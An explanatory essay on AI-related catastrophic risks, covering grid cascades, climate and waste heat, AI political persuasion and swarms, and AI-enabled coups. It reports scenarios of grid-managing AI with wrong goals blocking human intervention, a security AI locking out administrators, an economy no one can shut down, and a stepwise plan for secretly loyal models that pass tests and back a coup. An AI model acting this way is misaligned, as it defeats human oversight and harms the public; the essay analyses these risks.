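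### How AI could make cascades worse, or better

AI is becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications, and it needs data centres that themselves need power, water and communications. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn about this mutual dependence in *Load-Bearing*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues has the same mutual dependence, with control computers instead of AI. Data centres usually have backup generators, so they can run without the grid until the fuel runs out.

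They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. If a utility no longer employs people who can run its equipment by hand, or employs them but never lets them practise, an attack like the one in Ukraine in 2015 could cut power for much longer than six hours.

Shared suppliers are another problem. A handful of cloud companies already host a large part of the world's computing, and if most utilities also bought the same AI model, its copies might all make the same error during an unusual heatwave. Engineers normally count on neighbouring grids to help when one is in trouble, but those grids would be less able to help if they were making the same mistake.

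On the other hand, people can be too slow. In Spain, operators had to connect shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand. ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of this capacity was running at 12:32, and the rest couldn't be connected in time. Faster automatic control might have helped, and it wouldn't have needed a modern AI model.

AI might therefore prevent many small blackouts while making a rare, very large one more likely. Utilities would find this trade-off hard to judge, because the benefits would appear every year and the harm perhaps once in several decades. Pendleton and colleagues compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They want safeguards in place before AI is so deeply embedded that it is too expensive to remove. That seems sensible even if a continental blackout is unlikely,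 since spare controls and trained staff are also useful in ordinary storms.

### What would a three-month shortage cost?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which US utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goal. The systems balance supply and demand by imposing longer and longer blackouts. People buy batteries in response, which raises demand. By 2028, some of the systems block human intervention altogether.

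The scenario doesn't specify the size of the shortage, so Stix and colleagues assume that 5–15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months. They multiply the missing electricity by an estimate of what each megawatt-hour (MWh) is worth to the people who go without it:

- The low estimate is 82 million MWh at $10,000 each, or $0.82 trillion. (The paper prints "billion", which is a slip.)
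- The high estimate is 246 million MWh at $15,000 each, or $3.69 trillion.

The midpoint is about $2.26 trillion, which the paper calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The value per MWh comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, firms could bring in generators and governments could ration power to put hospitals and waterworks first, which would lower the cost per MWh, but bankruptcies and broken supply chains would raise it. The method also can't distinguish between everyone losing a tenth of their electricity and a tenth of the population losing all of it, though the difference matters a lot.

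In a second scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system meant to protect computers from attack locks out administrators and brings hospitals and ports almost to a standstill. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost by scaling up the damage from two hurricanes to the entire United States. They get anything from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, which shows how imprecise such estimates are.

For comparison, they put the cost of a pandemic like Covid-19 at $14.4 trillion, more than six times their midpoint for the blackout. They class both blackout scenarios as "bounded", meaning difficult but possible to contain, and give no probability for either estimate.

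### From a long blackout to permanent collapse

A blackout on this scale would be a catastrophe. It would be an existential one only if every attempt at recovery also failed, and the argument for that is much weaker.

**Restarting the grid.** Most large power stations need outside electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators therefore carry out a "black start". They begin with a few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams, use them to start others, and reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. This is easier if a neighbouring grid can supply the first electricity. Operators also need working communications, but the batteries at substations and phone masts often last only hours. Some of ENTSO-E's recommendations cover black-start ability, testing and communications.

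Large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, are slow to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build many of them to order, and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. If an attack destroyed hundreds of them, some areas could be short of power for years. But most cyberattacks on power grids switch equipment off and leave it intact, as in Ukraine. US government researchers wrecked a diesel generator with remote commands in a 2007 test, but destroying equipment at hundreds of different sites would be far harder. Utilities also hold spares, and a damaged grid can supply essential services long before it can supply everyone.

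**Water and food.** Water is more urgent than food, because people can survive only a few days without it and most cities need electric pumps to supply it. Treatment plants often have generators, but these need fuel deliveries. Shops hold a few days' food, and there is much more further up the supply chain. World grain stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's consumption, and people could eat much of the maize that the United States now turns into animal feed and fuel. The hard part would be moving the food, because lorries need diesel and most fuel pumps need electricity.

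Hurricane Maria in 2017 left parts of Puerto Rico without electricity for months. The government later accepted an estimate of 2,975 deaths from the storm and its aftermath, about 0.1% of the population. A slow and badly run response probably worsened this terrible toll, but society on the island did not collapse. Puerto Rico could, however, get fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland. In a blackout across all of North America, far more people would need help and there would be far fewer people elsewhere to provide it.

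### Would most Americans die in a year without power?

The best-known claim that most people would die without modern infrastructure is associated with the US EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear explosion high above a country could produce such a pulse and damage electronics over a huge area. At a hearing in 2008, the congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel in which a pulse leads to the deaths of 90% of Americans within a year, and asked whether this was realistic. The commission's chairman, William Graham, thought the figure was about right. He reasoned that without modern infrastructure the country could support perhaps 30 million people in a mostly rural economy. Graham and Peter Pry, who had also worked for the commission, later repeated the figure of up to 90% in testimony to Congress.

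Critics object that the number started in a novel and that the commission never published a calculation that produces it. They also doubt that the blackout would last a year. In 2019 the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute concluded that a single pulse could black out several states but probably not the whole country, and that it would damage few large transformers. Supporters of the commission replied that the institute had underestimated the pulse.

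That dispute is about how long the power would stay off, not what would happen if it stayed off for a year. Graham had a point about the consequences. Modern farming, water treatment and medicine can't support today's population without energy, and deaths could run into the tens of millions or more. But the 90% estimate depends on people failing to restore even a little power in the most important places, and on almost no food arriving from abroad. Both look unlikely unless the rest of the world has lost power too.

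Even if the claim were correct, more than 30 million Americans would survive, along with nearly everyone in other countries. Before the first public power stations opened in the 1880s, well over a billion people lived without electricity, and their descendants built the grid in a few decades. Survivors of a blackout would start with books, tools, engineers and plenty of salvageable equipment. Some things would be harder, such as feeding cities too large for local farms to supply, but it's difficult to see why the survivors would never recover.

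The loss would be permanent only if something kept stopping people from restoring these services. A hostile AI system that survived the blackout could, in principle, break into every grid that people tried to restart. But it would need its own electricity and working computers, and repair crews could keep the first small grids off any computer network and run them by hand, if enough crew members still knew how.

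## Could AI turn climate change into an existential threat?

A damaged climate would be much harder to repair than a power grid, because some of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for thousands of years. But climate change by itself probably won't end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and AI's present energy use adds too little warming to change that. A more speculative danger is that an economy run by AI could keep growing long after it has met people's needs, until it overheats the planet or uses up the land and water people need to live.

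### Is climate change an existential risk by itself?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He looked for ways climate change could kill everyone or stop survivors from rebuilding, and found none convincing. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate, would probably take far more warming than fossil fuels can cause. Extreme heat could empty whole regions, but Ord noted that people could still survive the heat in many coastal and upland areas even if the world warmed by 20 °C. The 1 in 1,000 figure is his own judgement, and he doesn't claim to have ruled out unknown mechanisms.

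In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have studied the worst cases too little for anyone to feel reassured. They call warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 "extreme" and note that few studies estimate the total damage at that level. They are more worried about indirect effects than about heat alone. Warming could worsen wars and epidemics, and it could strain so many societies at once that they fail together. It could also leave people unable to recover from another disaster they would have survived in a stable climate.

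One example of this last danger involves a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a collapse grounded the aircraft for several years, the warming the particles had prevented would happen very quickly, when people were least able to cope with it.

Some of the direct effects are alarming too. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of four leading maize regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. The world could cover one such loss by drawing on grain stocks and feeding less maize to animals. Covering such losses nearly every year would be much harder, and poor countries would suffer most from the higher prices. That could be a catastrophe without coming close to human extinction.

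Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in the same journal that climate research already relies too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Recent news supports them on emissions. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article in the climate publication Carbon Brief, reports that global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. The article covers the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) latest *World Energy Outlook*, which still puts the world on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century.

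Moderate emissions can still produce extreme warming if the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect. The best estimate is that doubling the CO2 in the air eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If the true figure is 4 °C, emissions now expected to cause 2.4 °C of warming could cause around 3 °C, which Kemp and colleagues would call extreme. They are right that this deserves more study, but they show only that a catastrophe is possible and say little about what would make one permanent, so they give no strong reason to raise Ord's estimate much.

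### How much does AI emit?

AI runs in data centres, which also handle email, films and other online services. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*. Consumption at data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

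In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. It notes that this is slightly more than Japan uses today. The *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, gives a similar figure of about 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes that figure to a scenario in which governments carry out the policies they have firmly developed.

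Data centres' emissions depend on how their electricity is generated. By 2030, the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Worldwide, data centres' emissions are projected to rise by 70% while their electricity use doubles, so each unit of electricity would produce about 15% less CO₂.

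Data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of CO2 emissions a year when the IEA published *AI and climate change* in 2025. That figure, which excludes their backup generators, was 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes that came from burning fuel. In 2026, the agency projected that data centres would cause around 350 million tonnes in 2035.

It is easy to work out roughly how much warming this would cause. A rule of thumb from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, is that every trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Emitting 350 million tonnes a year for 50 years adds up to 17.5 billion tonnes:

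17.5 billion ÷ 1,000 billion × 0.45 °C ≈ 0.008 °C

Even if the IEA's projection is ten times too low, the resulting warming would be under a tenth of a degree. Data centres can strain a local grid or raise people's bills, but their emissions could not plausibly cause an existential catastrophe.

### How much could AI save, and would the savings last?

AI can also reduce emissions. It can find methane leaks in satellite images, so that oil and gas companies can repair them sooner. It can cut a building's energy use by around 10% by controlling heating and cooling better, and save 5–10% in transport by improving routes and driving. The IEA estimates that widespread adoption of such existing applications would cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025) puts this at around 5% of energy-related emissions.

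The potential saving is four times what data centres would emit in the IEA's main projection, so AI would only have to deliver a quarter of it to offset those emissions. But the IEA doesn't see enough momentum to ensure this. Many energy companies lack digital skills, their data is scattered across different systems, and much of their equipment isn't networked. The estimate also leaves out any scientific breakthroughs that AI might make, such as a much better battery, which could matter more than everything it includes.

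Some of the saving may disappear through the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient. If AI cut the emissions from each kilometre of driving by 10% and people then drove 11% further, total emissions would be almost unchanged (0.9 × 1.11 = 0.999). Self-driving cars could easily have this effect, because people who can work or sleep on the way might accept longer journeys and stop taking the train.

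AI itself shows how far growth in use can outrun gains in efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that held for everything AI data centres did in 2025, they did at least 15 times as much work as the year before, because their electricity use rose by 50%. Not all of this growth is rebound, since some would have happened without the efficiency gains. People have also moved on to tasks that use more energy, such as making videos, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

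IEA analysts write in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, that it is an overstatement to say AI could supercharge climate change or will solve the problem alone. The arithmetic supports both points. Saving the full 1.4 billion tonnes every year for 50 years would prevent only about 0.03 °C of warming.

### Cheaper oil and other indirect effects

The figures so far cover the electricity AI uses and the energy it could save, but AI also changes what other industries do. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report funded by Germany's research ministry, focuses on the indirect harms that can result. It defines systemic environmental risks as those that come mainly from building AI into economies and infrastructure, and that can spread and grow through feedback effects. The harm can be out of proportion to its cause, unfairly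 distributed and irreversible.

The framework has three levels. The first is the conditions under which companies develop AI, such as weak regulation, pressure for profit and secrecy about what the systems do. These conditions set off the second level, mechanisms that amplify harm, including rebound effects and early choices that become hard to undo. The third level is the damage, such as polluted land or the loss of local knowledge about how to look after it.

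One of their case studies, on oil and gas, illustrates the rebound mechanism. Suppose an oil field costs $75 a barrel to operate while oil sells for $70, so the company leaves the oil in the ground. AI might cut costs by 10%, to $67.50, by interpreting geological surveys better and predicting when pumps will fail, which would make the field profitable. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so about 2.2 million extra barrels a day, roughly 2% of world consumption, would emit as much as the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035.

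Some of the oil from the new field would replace other oil, because it would lower the price and drive some other producers out of business. AI may also make solar panels and batteries cheaper, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of which effect is larger. Still, the example shows that AI's effect on the price of fossil fuels could easily matter more than its own electricity use.

The new gas power plants at American data centres are an example of a choice that is hard to undo. Connecting to the grid is slow, so some developers are building their own plants. The IEA thinks these could have a capacity of 15–27 gigawatts by 2030. At roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, 27 gigawatts running continuously would emit about 95 million tonnes a year, and a gas plant can run for 30 years or more. The owners will want their money back even if cleaner power becomes cheaper.

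Schön and colleagues also worry about AI's effects on public information and "digital solutionism", the habit of expecting technology to fix problems that need political decisions. If leaders put off cutting emissions because they expect AI to solve climate change, the delay could do more harm than the data centres. AI would then be a risk factor in Ord's sense, though probably a small one as long as climate change itself carries little existential risk.

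The evidence for the framework is fairly thin. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol, one author chose which sources to include, and the case studies rest on six interviews, two for each industry. They say the interviews are illustrative, and they don't estimate how large any of the indirect effects are. The report is a useful guide to what to measure, and it supports concern about serious, lasting environmental damage, but not about extinction or collapse.

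### An economy that outgrows human needs

All of this assumes the economy keeps growing at roughly its usual speed. The IEA estimates that extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because it expects most of that growth to come from office work in rich countries. But if AI could run factories, mines and building sites without human workers, it could build more robots and power stations, then use those to build still more. Some researchers think such an economy could grow by 30% a year or more, compared with about 3% today.

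A fast-growing economy would eventually have a heat problem even if it emitted no CO2. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a lorry or a computer chip. The world's energy use is about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which can be roughly checked against an IEA figure. According to the IEA, saving 13 exajoules would cut final energy consumption by 3%, so total final consumption must be about 430 exajoules a year, or 1.4 × 10¹³ watts. Adding the heat lost in power stations and refineries brings the total to around 2 × 10¹³ watts.

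The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the average waste heat is

2 × 10¹³ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

This is less than 2% of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases and other pollutants people have added to the air. But if energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach about 3.9 W/m², almost exactly the effect of doubling the CO2 in the air. At a steady annual growth rate g, a hundredfold rise takes ln(100)/ln(1 + g) years.

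| Rise in energy use | Average waste heat | Years at 2% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 W/m² | 116 | 78 | 9 |
| 100 times | 3.9 W/m² | 233 | 156 | 18 |
| 1,000 times | 39 W/m² | 349 | 234 | 26 |

These rates apply to energy use, which usually grows more slowly than the economy and has grown by roughly 2% a year over the past half century.

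A hundredfold rise would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. The oceans take decades or longer to warm up, so at 30% growth much of this warming would come after the hundredfold rise. With a thousandfold rise, waste heat would equal about 16% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the planet would warm by 30 °C if warming rose in proportion. That proportion can't be relied on at such extremes, but most of the planet would probably be too hot for people. Computer chips work at temperatures that would kill a person, so the machines might keep running.

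Unlike CO2, which keeps trapping heat long after emissions stop, waste heat would stop warming the planet as soon as people switched the machines off, and the planet would slowly cool. Waste heat could therefore cause an existential catastrophe only if nobody could or would switch the machines off in time.

### Would solar power avoid the problem?

The calculation assumes that all the energy is new heat, which is true of coal, gas, nuclear fission and fusion because they release energy stored in fuel. Fossil fuels couldn't power such an economy, since known reserves would last less than a year at a hundred times today's energy use. Solar panels on the ground add much less new heat, because the sunlight they collect would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. They only move some of that heat to wherever people use the electricity.

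Solar panels add some heat if they are darker than the ground they cover. Suppose 250 watts of sunlight falls on a square metre of pale desert that reflects 35% of it. A panel that reflects 10% would absorb about 63 watts more than the sand did, while producing 50 watts of electricity at 20% efficiency. On darker ground that reflects 15%, the panel would add only about 13 watts. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 150 watts to supply the same 50, so solar adds less heat even in the desert and much less on darker ground.

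However, solar power needs a lot of land. Generating 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a hundred times today's energy use, would take 40 million square kilometres of panels at 50 watts per square metre. That is more than a quarter of the Earth's land, and nearly as much as all the world's farmland and pasture. Better panels would reduce the area, and so would using electric machines, which waste less energy than engines. Moving the computers into space would save land and keep their heat away from the Earth, but collecting solar power in space and beaming it down would still warm the planet.

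People seem unlikely to want so much energy for themselves. If ten billion people each used as much as the average American does now, the world would need about five times today's total. An economy using twenty times that much would be spending most of its energy on something other than human comfort. It might be doing things people value, such as scientific research on an enormous scale, or it might be growing only because nobody could stop it.

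### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how an economy could grow in this way. In his story, companies start using AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions. The assistants work so well that managers let them direct staff themselves, and companies that don't do this fall behind. Soon, highly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with each other, because other automated companies respond faster than people can.

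Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can eventually supply everything it needs without human workers. At first, people benefit from cheap goods and generous retirement packages. But the companies become too complicated for anyone to tell whether they still serve people or only keep them content. By the time it is clear that they don't serve people, nobody can shut them down, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much. The companies keep expanding and use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, until nobody can survive.

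The story describes the most extreme form of structural harm. No one in it wants this to happen, and no single AI system takes over the world. Critch's main point is that replacing any one company or manager wouldn't help, because competition would push their successors towards the same decisions.

Critics reasonably reply that a production web would have to be physically independent of people. Making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers, and automating all of them, along with the mines and power stations they depend on, is far harder than automating an office. That difficulty might give people years of warning. Robots that could build other robots would shorten that time, but no production web exists yet, and no company could run for long without people.

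People would also own the companies, at least at first, and few shareholders would want their company to poison them. Paul Christiano made a related objection in the discussion under Critch's essay. He argued that AI systems acting in their owners' interests would warn the owners of the danger and help them avoid it, so the story seems to need misaligned systems as well as competition. Critch has a partial answer, because an owner who had been warned might still not want to be the only one to stop expanding if each owner gains by expanding and shares the damage with everyone else.

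Governments exist to solve this kind of problem, and they have sometimes succeeded. They banned leaded petrol and agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies made money from both. They could do so again only if they still had some power over the companies. Ordinary people might be priced out of land and energy long before the environment became unliveable, and a government that relied on the production web for income and advice might not protect them.

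Of the resources in the story, oxygen is the least likely to run short, because burning every known reserve of fossil fuel would use up only about 0.3% of the oxygen in the air. Farmland and fresh water are much easier to exhaust, as the area needed for solar panels suggests.

The production web is therefore possible in principle, but it needs a long series of developments that nobody has observed. Environmental damage would be what kills people, but they would already have lost control of the economy by the time the production web destroyed their farmland, so the scenario is mainly an argument about disempowerment.

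If AI made energy use grow very quickly, people might not have time to negotiate limits on it. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and global CO2 emissions may have peaked 33 years later. Energy use that grew by 30% a year for that long would rise more than 5,000-fold, though physical limits would surely slow it long before then.

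## Could AI end democracy permanently?

Voters can make their government restrain harmful companies only while the government answers to them. AI could weaken their control over it by distorting what they believe, helping a small group take power, or helping a regime keep it. Distorted beliefs are a risk factor, because they make other dangers harder to deal with, but people can still change their minds. A coup could be a catastrophe, although many countries have recovered from coups. A regime that could never fall would be permanent disempowerment. AI might make such a regime possible for the first time, but probably only if no independent countries were left to oppose it.

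### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiments took place in the UK. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which was told which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, their final ratings were 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of a control group. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month.

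Tailoring arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points to AI's persuasiveness, although many people had feared that this was how AI would persuade voters. The amount of information mattered much more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. The most persuasive setups produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of these were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lying doesn't seem to be why these setups worked, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

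Small groups could use these methods too. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger version of GPT-4o.

AI is also more persuasive than highly skilled human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

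Most of this advantage seems to come from writing speed. The AI answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only matched debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

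Voters are probably harder to move on a presidential candidate than on a policy they have hardly thought about. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports an experiment on candidate preferences around the 2024 US election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, which AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* notes is about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect in the study lasted more than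 a month.

The effects may not carry over to real campaigns, because these participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would have to find people willing to argue about politics with a chatbot.

As a rough calculation, suppose 5% of voters have a conversation that makes 2 in every 100 of them switch to a candidate from the candidate's opponent. Then 0.1% of all voters switch, which moves the margin by 0.2 points. That could decide a very close election, such as the 2000 presidential election in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but it would not change the result of most others.

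### Has AI changed real elections?

The best test outside a survey is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them joined a platform for conversations with AI. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The hidden persuasion barely changed their political views. The few who joined were more interested in politics than most voters, which may have made them harder to persuade. But the result suggests that the large effects in earlier experiments depended on people taking part in an open argument about one issue.

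Campaigns spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements for the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026). Most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reports that many did not disclose the use of AI, because state laws differ.

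The advertisements don't seem to have achieved much. James Talarico, a Democrat, won the Senate race in Texas although he was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people). Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republicans lost heavily elsewhere too. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements. Republican strategists also told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. After a meeting of researchers just before the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that basic questions about the technology's effectiveness were unanswered.

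Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt things that are real. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry about this. If voters know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on video taking a bribe can call the video fake. Chatbots are not yet much help in settling such disputes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. The same chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories.

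### Crowds of AI personas

Thousands of AI accounts could make an opinion look popular, which may work better than a single chatbot's arguments because people are often influenced by what others around them think.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep consistent identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they post, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. They can also work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. That method may work less well against a swarm, because its accounts could have different habits, interests and slang.

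Suppose 200 people post regularly in a town's online forum, and an operator adds 50 AI personas. For months the personas discuss football and roadworks. When a local election approaches, they start to say, in different words, that they have lost faith in the vote count. The operator controls a fifth of the forum's regular posters, but to other members they look like dozens of neighbours who reached the same conclusion separately. The operator can also try many versions of the message and keep whichever gets the best response.

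Schroeder and colleagues also worry that a swarm could harass a journalist or official until they left public life. It could fill the web with false stories so that future AI models learn from them, which a pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda already appears to be attempting. In the extreme case, years of manufactured doubt about courts and electoral commissions could make the public accept a leader postponing elections in the name of an emergency.

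So far this is mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes true swarms from sets of fake personas that people still direct, and concludes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 seems to have been directed by people. According to Ahmed, its operatives used ChatGPT to create seven fake reporters and tried to place almost 100 of their fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, some of which published them.

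Past operations have also struggled to find an audience. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes it much cheaper to write posts and run accounts, but that doesn't mean people will read them. Platforms can require proof of identity and look for statistically unlikely coordination. But their incentives are mixed, because fake accounts make them look busier.

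### Could distorted beliefs become permanent?

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI's influence on culture could be especially hard to reverse. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting. But if AI writes most of the stories they read, chooses which ones they see and takes the place of many of their friends, it could change what they value. They might then see nothing to object to, because they would judge the change by values AI had helped form.

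The difficulty is real, but the argument comes from a short, speculative workshop paper that doesn't test it. It is also hard to know what evidence would count against the argument, since people could be satisfied with their culture in either a healthy society or a captured one. Values have always changed from one generation to the next, and few people call this a catastrophe. The change would be irreversible only if AI systems pushed nearly everyone in the same direction and kept doing so. That seems unlikely while several companies and countries build AI with different aims, and people can compare what they hear with prices, hospitals and their own streets.

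Persuasion by itself is a risk factor, because a public that can't agree on basic facts will find it harder to notice or resist a leader who is dismantling the courts. Persuasion is also one of the many lesser harms that add up in the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario.

### Why coups have needed so many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their own power, for example by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses both in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). Mature democracies have resisted military coups very well, but they have done less well against executive coups. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but most observers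 considered it authoritarian by 2020.

Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how a military coup works. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup will succeed. They capture the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of the army may be enough, even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because none of them knows what the rest think and it is dangerous to ask.

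A bluff like this can fail if enough people refuse to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and 190 of them voted to end martial law. Yoon backed down about six hours after his declaration.

Coup plotters who succeed still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which soldiers took power but eventually handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. The soldiers had friends and family in that society and depended on its officials, traders and workers. A ruler who no longer needed citizens' work would have less reason to give in.

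### How AI could replace those people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the most detailed study of how this could change. It concerns future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build these systems would be best placed to misuse them.

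Most directly, AI could do the work of people who might otherwise refuse. Today a president who wants to spy on the opposition has to find officials willing to do it, and any of them could resign or talk to a newspaper. An AI system built to follow the president's instructions would do neither. AI could replace soldiers in the same way. American soldiers swear loyalty to the Constitution and mostly expect their colleagues to respect it, but Davidson thinks current law might allow military robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief. A leader might then acquire such robots without a secret plan, through a procurement contract that nobody had read carefully.

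A small group could also keep the strongest AI to itself. An executive coup is usually a long struggle, in which a leader tries to gain control of courts, parties and the press while opponents try to stop them. If the leader had AI that could do the work of thousands of brilliant lawyers, strategists and hackers, and the opponents had only last year's public models, the leader might have a very large advantage.

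Secret loyalty is the strangest possibility. It means that an AI system appears to serve its users normally but will side with one person when it matters. One way this could lead to a coup is as follows:

1. The head of an AI company and a few trusted engineers alter a model's training so that it is secretly loyal to the head of the company.
2. The model does much of the work of building later models, and passes the loyalty on to them.
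3. The government and the armed forces adopt these models because they are the best available. Tests find nothing wrong.
4. During a constitutional crisis, the loyal systems act together on the company head's orders. Other systems wait, because it is unclear who has the authority to command them.
5. The company head announces that the takeover is complete. By the time anyone can organise resistance, this is true.

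The loyal systems could be a minority, just as the plotters in an army can be. Davidson suggests that 10% might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during constitutional crises.

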